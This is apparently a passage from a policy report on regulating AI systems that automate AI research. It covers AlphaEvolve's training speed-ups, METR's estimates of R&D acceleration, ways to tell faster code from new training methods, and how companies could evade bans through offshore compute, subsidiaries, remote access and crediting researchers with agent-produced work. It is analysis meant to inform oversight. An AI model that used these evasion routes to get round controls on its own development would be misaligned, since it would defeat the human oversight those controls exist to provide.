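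The user starts by providing instructions, an example program and the evaluator, none of which has to mention AI. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) used the agent to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. TPUs are chips that Google also uses to train its Gemini models.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a routine for multiplying large matrices 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models wrote AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so Gemini helped speed up its own training.

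The two figures imply how much of the training time the routine took. If a 23% speed-up means that the chips complete 1.23 times as many calls per hour, each call takes 1 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 81.3% of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. The routine's share s of the training time is then

s = 0.01 ÷ 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

If the time per call instead fell by 23%, the share was 0.01 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 4.3%. Either share is plausible for one routine in a large program, so the two figures are consistent, although outsiders can't check them against Google's records. Because the share is so small, training would have taken only about 5% less time even if AlphaEvolve had made the routine instantaneous.

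To save more, agents have to find other routines. Suppose they find twelve separate savings of 1% in a year. Each saving applies to the time that the others leave, so the training time falls to

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

of what it was, or 11.4% less. In the original time, the company could do about 13% more training. At the estimated pace of algorithmic progress, a doubling every nine months, the twelve savings are worth about seven weeks. It would take 69 of them to halve the training time.

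The gains from faster code are also limited. Chips can't exceed their rated speed, and large training runs already reach perhaps half of it, so software that performs the same calculation on the same chips could at most double the speed. That is worth about nine months of algorithmic progress. To go further, engineers have to change the calculation, for example by designing a model that needs fewer operations, which most people would call AI research.

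The request may stay the same when the work crosses this line. Someone could give an agent a program whose score is a small model's test error and make the same generic request for a better score. The agent would then search for a better training method.

Better methods probably matter more than faster code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. It also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faster code can't explain this, because it lets a company perform more operations per hour without getting more out of each one. A ban that permitted faster code but stopped work on better methods would still restrain the larger source of progress.

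*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat the original's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The system also performed well with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A licensing scheme for the leading companies' agents would therefore not cover everyone who can do this kind of work.

### Agents on research tasks

Anthropic's code-speed test, in which each new model must speed up a program that trains a small AI system, is almost purely generic optimization. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people given the same amount of time. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting code. A program that no specialist has tuned leaves far more room for improvement than Gemini's training software, where a 23% gain on one routine was notable enough to announce.

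METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with agents to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

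Random assignment rules out the possibility that the best engineers chose the best model. But this was a pilot with a single task, and both groups had AI help, so the figure measures only the gain from Opus 4.6 to a later model and excludes whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed. The result is most informative about waiting periods. A rule that kept engineers on the older model would have made this task take nearly twice as long, but they could still have finished it.

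Agents have also done well on less clearly defined work. IFP reports that in Anthropic's safety project of April 2026, agents improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers managed 23% over a similar period of five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group. A program could also score the results, which made the research resemble optimization. Still, it was a whole research project in a field that most proposed bans would allow.

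Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models on a wider range of tasks for METR. They estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and have been doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, they now reach up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

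AI models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade the answers. This is a problem for a ban that exempts ordinary optimization, because a program can easily measure running time or test error, so the exemption would cover the work that agents do best.

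### What Anthropic's records show

A tester chooses the tasks in an experiment, so the results may not reflect a company's research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a real company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

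METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested.

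The cause is harder to establish than the speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

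The choice of models also affects the result. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with one jump, at the Mythos models. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A regulator who tested only products on sale might therefore notice the acceleration late.

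Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes Model 2, an unreleased model reserved for internal use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares its scores with those of Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On the general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. The research test seems somewhat erratic, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5. But if the gap is real, a company can make a model much better at the company's own research while a general index hardly moves, and a rule based on such an index would miss the change.

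Experts can also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even when they have the same internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

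### Google's figures and the older, mundane work

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. An internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

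The 88% doesn't measure how much people contributed, because an engineer who corrects an agent's course with one sentence counts as steering the work just as much as one who rewrites half the program. The other 12% or so may matter more to a drafter, because a rule requiring human involvement in every change would have forbidden those changes.

A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The agents' contribution may have grown quickly during the autumn. He may also have used the term loosely, since the article describes the approach as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. By that definition, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving would also count as recursive self-improvement.

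Amodei notes that models have long done mundane work of this kind. A ban that covered it would therefore require companies to stop using agents for engineering work that the agents have handled for a year or more. This history also makes it easy for companies to argue that whatever their agents do next is a continuation of mundane work.

### Code, compute and judgement

Several things could keep faster coding from speeding up research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's effective output in all the models he uses, though some of his colleagues disagree.

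A simple model gives a sense of the arithmetic. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else that researchers do. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

If code accounts for only a third of the contribution, the factor is 8^(1/3) = 2. Both results depend on the quality of the new code, which there is reason to doubt.

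*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. The tools made programmers more productive, but software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Most of these firms don't do frontier AI research, but Anthropic reports the same bottleneck. A company could relieve it by letting agents review each other's code. A law requiring people to approve each change would prevent this if inspectors enforced it seriously, and it would slow research even if it never defined the term.

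Compute for experiments is probably a tighter limit. Cotra works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers' labour to double Anthropic's overall progress. She treats progress as growth in effective compute. If only the methods improve faster, their rate of improvement has to more than double. For example, if methods used to supply half of the growth, that half has to triple:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

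Cotra assumes that progress on methods speeds up by a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as research accelerates, so she estimates about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, though people are poor judges of their own speed.

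The same calculation is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to limit AI research, because ten times as much labour only doubles progress. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute cap would therefore restrain a company even if no auditor could tell which of its agents were doing research. But faster code partly offsets the cap. If the twelve savings applied to experiments as well as to the main training run, the company could run about 13% more experiments on the same chips.

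Small experiments can also mislead. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An agent that tested it only at the smaller scale might discard it. Davidson agrees that this counts against a runaway acceleration but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

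The remaining obstacle is deciding what to try. AlphaEvolve needed a good evaluator, and writing one can be slow. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which hidden constraints and scoring rules led to valid solutions. Someone at Google also had to recognize that a particular routine was worth speeding up. If people still make most of these choices, a generic request may carry out a research decision that an engineer has already made, and the engineer's notes could reveal the request's purpose even when its wording doesn't.

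Designing a law around this limit would be unwise, however. IFP considers the evidence on research judgement less clear than the evidence on coding, but it cites Anthropic's findings that its models quickly became proficient at open-ended tasks over an eight-month period. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

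### Judging the request, the code or the use

Rule writers could try to separate generic optimization from AI research by what someone asked for, what code the agent changed, or where the result ended up.

Requests are the easiest to inspect, because a company can search the instructions its agents receive. But a search for requests about AI research would miss a request to speed up a matrix multiplication, even when the routine is part of Gemini's training software. It would also wrongly flag a student asking for help with a machine learning course, a hospital that wants a better program for reading X-rays, and a safety researcher retraining a small model to study deception. The company also controls this evidence, since its own staff and agents write the requests.

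A law based on the code being changed would catch more. It could list the programs that an agent may not change without approval, such as a frontier company's training software and the programs that prepare its data. The law would then cover AlphaEvolve's routine if it was part of that software, whatever the request said. But it is hard to decide where the list should end. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, includes data centre scheduling, circuit design and improvements to code produced by compilers among AlphaEvolve's uses. A better schedule can free chips for training without any change to the training software. If the list covered everything on which training depends, it would include compilers and general software for AI chips, and the encryption project might need approval. Even a short list would wrongly stop an agent from closing a security hole in the training software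 or adding a monitor that detects sabotage.

The best way to judge whether a faster routine matters is by its use, because it does nothing for AI progress until someone uses it to build or study a model. The encryption code would stay unrestricted unless someone used it in a training run. Dean and Larsen would have companies log the user, model, programs and data of each job. Such a log, together with the records of code changes that software companies already keep, could help an auditor trace a routine in a training run back to the agent that wrote it. An outside customer's agent might have written the routine, so the auditor would also need to look beyond the company's own agents, as with the exemption for serving customers.

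When an agent writes code, nobody may know how it will eventually be used, so the rule would have to apply when the company adopts the code. By then the improvement exists, and an engineer who has seen it could write her own version. The rule would also cover a lot of harmless code, such as changes to the format of a log. At a company where agents write more than 80% of the code, almost every training run will include some of their work. A literal ban on using agents' code in training would force the company to go back to old software or rewrite most of its current software by hand.

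A compute cap based on Westover and Sheffield's definition has the opposite problem, because the work of finding a faster routine would barely count toward it. A regulator could correct for this by lowering the cap as the company's software became more efficient.

A limit on results applies whether a company's progress came from people, agents or a faster routine, so no one has to determine who did what. Kaplan discusses one such proposal, by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, so agents could keep improving that stage without approaching the limit.

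The most practical way to fix a ban may be to add a test of what the new code does to the model. An auditor could train a small model once with the old code and once with the new, using the same data in the same order. If the two models came out nearly identical, the change would have made training faster without altering the method. The law could permit such changes and require approval for the rest. AlphaEvolve's routine, the security fix and the new log format would presumably pass. A better way of choosing practice problems would fail, even if the request had been only for a higher score.

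The auditor would have to tolerate small rounding differences, and fixing a bug in the training software can change the model as much as a new method does. Like the yearly comparison of training methods, the test would miss better tools for agents. Its main drawback is that companies could keep the gains from faster code. Together, these gains could roughly double training speed on a given set of chips, and perhaps speed up inference even more, since inference often uses less of a chip's rated speed. A treaty with fixed compute limits would have to lower them to compensate.

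## Running experiments in non-party states: the record of export controls and research bans

An auditor can compare a company's old and new training code only if some law makes the company cooperate. A company might avoid the auditor, the compute cap and the waiting period by running its experiments in a state that hasn't joined the ban. No ban on AI research has existed yet, but there are related cases. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, and biologists have worked across borders where the rules differed.

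### Four things that can cross a border

Suppose a company in a member state wants to know whether a model learns better if it sees the hardest practice problems last. The company could send engineers to a non-party state to run the experiment, or ship chips there. Its engineers could also stay at home and use rented computers in the non-party state over the internet, or a laboratory there could run the experiment and tell the company the result. Depending on the route, people, chips, remote access or results would cross the border.

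Chips are the easiest to control. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that about three factories make all the processors at the heart of AI chips. Inspectors could count the processors leaving those factories.

People are harder to control, though there are fairly few of them. Scher estimates that the top AI companies have 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that the wider field, including hardware companies, has perhaps 100,000. He suggests borrowing from the measures that keep intelligence officers from defecting. These would severely restrict people who have done nothing wrong, and would achieve less once agents do most of the research, because an engineer can direct an agent in another country without travelling there. This remote access would still involve a contract,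 payments and a data centre operator who could keep records.

Results are the hardest to control because the lesson of an experiment may fit in a sentence, which an engineer can remember and repeat over the phone. "Show the hardest problems last" takes up 30 bytes. A 300-gigabyte trained model is ten billion times larger, and even that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Failed experiments are useful too, because they let the company avoid using its own compute on ideas that don't work.

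Some results are bulkier, such as a new dataset or thousands of lines of code. The company may also have to repeat a small foreign experiment at a larger scale, and if it does so at home, the compute counts toward its cap.

### Rules about sharing knowledge

American export law covers some knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's country of citizenship or permanent residence, and the employer may need a licence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rules exempt published information and basic research that the researchers intend to publish, so they would not restrict a training method described in a public paper.

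Scher cites these rules as a precedent for restricting AI research, but his most controversial example went badly for the government. In the 1990s American officials tried to control the release of encryption code, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued. An appeals court ruled for him, then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the decision isn't binding. The government relaxed the controls in 2000. By then, programmers in many countries were writing their own strong encryption software.

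A government can also restrict what its citizens do abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and several equipment suppliers withdrew their American staff within days. The rule worked quickly because the factories depended on a few foreign suppliers with a lot to lose, whereas AI research doesn't depend on such suppliers once the chips are in place.

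### Chips for subsidiaries

The first American controls on AI chips, also from October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could buy them through a subsidiary in another country. On November 17, 2023, the United States began requiring a licence for sales to buyers in any country if they or their ultimate parent companies were headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

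A treaty on AI research would need this kind of rule, but an accident of drafting made the rule's status uncertain. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the bureau, which runs export controls, moved the requirement into a new section of the rules in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chip sales worldwide. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement was still in force.

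The bureau confirmed on May 31, 2026 that a licence was required, and a spokesperson told reporters that the requirement had stood since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the episode a huge problem and said that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, "very likely at scale", according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. One source in the supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, but nobody has published a reliable count.

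Whether the purchases were evasion depends on whether the licence requirement still applied. If it did, as the bureau holds, unlicensed sellers broke the law, though some may have honestly misread it. If it had lapsed, the buyers were lawfully choosing a location. The outcome was much the same either way, because the guidance lets legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already have.

The controls have also changed with American policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. This change would have weakened any research limit that relied on chip controls, even if the research rules stayed the same.

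### Suitcases and rented servers

A company can also use chips it doesn't own. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips.

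Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the company would have had about 2,400. If each was as fast as an H100 and ran at half its rated speed, the servers would have reached MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (2,400 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or just under ten days

The arrangement was also slow to prepare. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge US Chip Curbs*, the engineers spent more than eight weeks in China working on the data and the training program, because they knew that large changes would be difficult once the data had left. They returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. Weeks of preparation hinder research that depends on repeated trial and error. But small experiments need much less data, and an engineer can run them over an ordinary connection.

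The company had first rented from the same data centre through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors tightened their audits, the data centre asked for a Malaysian entity instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors, owned by an offshore holding company. Malaysia's government began verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

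On the known facts, renting the servers is better described as avoidance than evasion. It may well have been legal, though the secrecy suggests otherwise. American controls generally don't cover remote use of a chip if nobody exports the chip, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). But Americans who support certain activities may need a licence, and giving someone remote access to controlled technology can count as an export. The Journal found that layers of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone in this trade was breaking the rules.

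### Attempts to cover remote access

Congress has tried to bring rented chips under export control. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate, and the new one was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Some other measures have moved faster, including three export-control measures aimed at China that lawmakers added to the annual defence bill in July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

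The act would let the bureau regulate remote access and decide which chips, countries and uses to cover, but would not itself forbid anything. A foreign person would have remote access if he used an American-controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. Read literally, this definition would not cover the engineers who flew to Malaysia if they did all their work inside the data centre. A rule based on where the customer is headquartered would cover them wherever they worked.

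In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS argues that the Senate version has a different gap because it defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In June 2026, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Voluntary reporting would be of little use against a data centre operator that had suggested the disguise itself.

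Even a mandatory rule would be hard to apply to research. A cloud company can see who is renting its chips and how many, but it usually can't tell an experiment on training methods from a hospital's image software without looking at the customer's code.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own controls, which separate access from transfer in much the same way. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would treat moving a restricted model onto overseas servers as an export, but not letting foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

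According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the tests for a restricted model in China's draft include training with 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) and a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments. The compute test alone would miss many strong models, since Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations. The ranking test could catch these models, but the draft doesn't name the assessments.

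Under the draft rules, Chinese companies running their own cloud services overseas might get licences automatically. The rules would exempt technology that is already public, so a company could use a published method anywhere. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign companies' servers abroad, as the engineers did in Malaysia. The public could comment on the draft until November 15.

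The part of the rules already in effect has required companies since October 16 to register certain transfers, such as licensing a technology for use overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration.

China's purpose is to keep control of its technology, and the draft doesn't restrict AI research itself. But it would leave a gap in another country's research ban. If an American waiting period kept a company from using its newest model for research, the company could send the same tasks to a Chinese model over the internet and get the answers back as text. The chips and weights would stay in China. An American rule could close this gap by covering the use of any recent frontier model, including a foreign company's.

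### Virus research and foreign sub-grants

In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scher points out that the pause applied to government money, though people often call it a pause on the research. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue, and officials could only ask scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that it had made exceptions for ten. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals individually.

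The best-known dispute over foreign work from that period concerns the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. It held an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The grant began a few months before the pause, so the pause can't have caused the work to move to China.

In 2016 NIH officials concluded that the pause did not cover the planned experiments, but they told EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH wrote that mice in one experiment had become sicker with an altered virus and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. NIH maintained that the work did not meet its definition of the restricted research. Some scientists insisted that it did, and the dispute continues. NIH also said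 the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

EcoHealth's choice to do the work in China was lawful. Bats there carry the viruses it was studying, and NIH had approved the Wuhan laboratory as a partner. But NIH couldn't check whether the laboratory met the grant's conditions, because the laboratory never provided the notebooks NIH asked for. The US government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025, and in May NIH stopped making awards that included foreign sub-grants until it had a better way to track them. An AI company that paid a foreign laboratory to run experiments would create the same problem for an auditor, so a law should make access to the laboratory's records a condition of payment.

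### An embryo made in New York

Mitochondrial replacement can prevent some inherited diseases. A doctor moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Since December 2015 Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to try this in patients, so American clinics can't get permission.

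In September 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced that a boy had been born that April after treatment in Mexico. The boy's Jordanian parents had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal neurological disease. Zhang said that Mexico had no rules against the procedure, but two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, argued that Mexican health regulations allowed such research only to treat infertility.

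Details that Zhang's team published in 2017 showed that they had made the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico for transfer to the mother's womb. Choosing Mexico for the transfer may have been lawful, but by the FDA's account the work in New York was a violation. The agency wrote to Zhang that he could not legally do that work without its permission. No court ruled on the matter.

An AI company could divide its work in the same way, designing an experiment at home, running it abroad and using the results at home. A law that covered only running experiments would apply to none of these steps, while one that also covered directing them and using their results would apply to the two done at home. The FDA could object to Zhang's case because part of the work took place in the United States, but it could do nothing about the publication, which explained the method to fertility clinics worldwide.

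### Binding companies and citizens abroad

The simplest remedy is to apply a country's ban to its own companies and citizens everywhere. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have covered foreign companies that Americans own or control, and the American parent pays the penalty for violations. A similar law for AI research would need a definition of control, access to records abroad and penalties large enough to deter a frontier company.

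Companies could restructure to avoid ownership thresholds. For example, a company could sell 51% of its overseas laboratory to a local partner and keep a contract for the results. The shell company in Kuala Lumpur shows how easily a parent company can put several layers between itself and a data centre. A founder could also move the headquarters to a non-party, although this would be expensive for a company with billions of dollars' worth of American data centres.

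The other state may also object. Since 1996, a European Union law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. A non-party that wanted an AI industry could pass a similar law, and a subsidiary there would then have to break one country's law or the other's. This remedy also does not cover a foreign company with foreign staff, the case that most worries opponents of a domestic ban.

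### Banning funding and hosting

Governments can also limit research abroad by restricting investment in it. Since January 2025, American rules have barred investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models above certain compute thresholds. American parent companies must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making such investments. MIRI's draft treaty forbids governments from assisting Banned Research, and a national law could forbid companies from doing the same.

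An investment ban works best on large, lasting projects with named owners. Buyers can get much research more cheaply through a consulting report or a subscription to a foreign laboratory's findings, and if the laboratory publishes its work, they can get it for free. A law could treat paying for restricted research as conducting it, but it would then have to distinguish commissioning new experiments from subscribing to a journal.

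A hosting ban would forbid data centres in member states from running restricted research for any customer. Operators would need to know who their customers were and what those customers were doing. The ban would help stop foreign companies from doing restricted research on chips rented in member states. But a company could avoid it by renting chips in a non-party state, where operators have no such duty.

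The United States could influence some of those operators through chip export licences, which could forbid restricted research on the chips and require inspections even if the host government had not joined the ban. This is probably the most useful remedy while nearly every advanced data centre depends on American chips. It would not cover chips that are smuggled, made domestically or already sold without conditions. The licensing office might also never learn of small experiments, because they need so few chips.

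### The Montreal Protocol's rules for non-parties

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to discourage states from staying out. Its members stopped importing CFCs, which damage ozone, from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans, from non-parties. A state that followed the rules without joining could get the same treatment as a member. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

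The trade rules were only part of the reason. From the early 1990s a fund paid poorer countries' costs, and chemical companies developed substitutes. Scher also warns that AI is a far bigger business, comparing a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the size of a market with the market value of a company, but Nvidia's sales alone passed $130 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025.

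An AI treaty could copy the ban on exports by barring members from supplying chips and chip-making machines to non-parties. It could copy the ban on imports by closing members' markets to non-parties' models and AI services. Both measures would need a coalition large enough that exclusion harmed non-parties, and China or the United States could probably withstand exclusion. If either stayed out, the trade rules would mainly put pressure on smaller states.

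The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but not on a clean circuit board. A ban on models trained with methods from forbidden experiments would face the same problem, because a model's weights don't show where the method came from.

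Supporters of a global ban would go beyond trade restrictions. For states that refuse to join, Scher lists sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes like those the United Nations imposed on North Korea, with the destruction of AI infrastructure as a last resort. He also shows a map of the countries that have violated the North Korean sanctions. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would want superintelligence once it understood that the technology would kill everyone, including its own leaders. It accepts that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction. This is a serious concession because many governments may see the odds that way or better. Enforcing the ban would then depend on whether its members were willing to use force over research whose danger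 the other state denied.

### Would a domestic ban move research to China?

Opponents of a domestic limit argue that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones stood still. American companies could also move their experiments abroad, but Malaysia or the Gulf states would suit them better than China, where American export controls keep advanced chips scarce. The strongest worry about China is therefore that its own companies would overtake American ones, and extending the limit to American companies' research abroad would not address that.

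IFP wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage the more cautious countries and companies. It recommends extending the American lead first, by closing gaps in chip controls and countering unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. On this view, a slowdown is less risky once the gaps are closed.

The AI Futures Project argues that an American limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new American algorithms to use or steal. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies without new American work to copy would advance at between a third (4 ÷ 12) and two thirds (8 ÷ 12) of the previous American pace.

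That is a guess about a situation that has never occurred, and it depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is only one of several factors, a halt would gain less than a year.

The form of the limit also affects whether foreign developers gain an advantage. The AI Futures Project considers barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended, and expects that they would often release models to the public before then. A Chinese developer could then use an American company's new model for research while the company had to wait. To prevent this, American companies would have to keep foreign developers off their services, which they have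 not fully managed so far. A cap on research compute would not create this problem, though existing models could still be copied.

Poor security complicates the objection. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies could not protect their models from a determined state, so racing ahead might let China steal the most capable ones soon after they are finished. A slowdown might even widen the American lead later, but only if companies used the time to improve security quickly.

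The group accepts that a domestic limit could gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain decades. It would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but American officials would need to notice in time. That could become harder if China restricts foreign access to its most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Chinese authorities had discussed doing so, according to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne.

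## Crediting people with AI-produced results: patent rules and publication studies

A company that keeps its experiments at home could still evade some bans by crediting its researchers with work done by its AI agents. This could work under a rule that depends on who did the research, such as the Beijing statement's test of human approval and assistance, but not under MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research by both people and AI systems.

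Suppose an agent studies a month of failed training runs and suggests that a model would learn better if the hardest practice problems came last. The agent plans the experiment, runs it and drafts a report. A researcher then enters the idea in the company's project register as her own, approves the plan without reading it and signs the report. The register entry is false, and an inspector who relied on her approval and signature, though both are genuine, would overestimate her part in the work.

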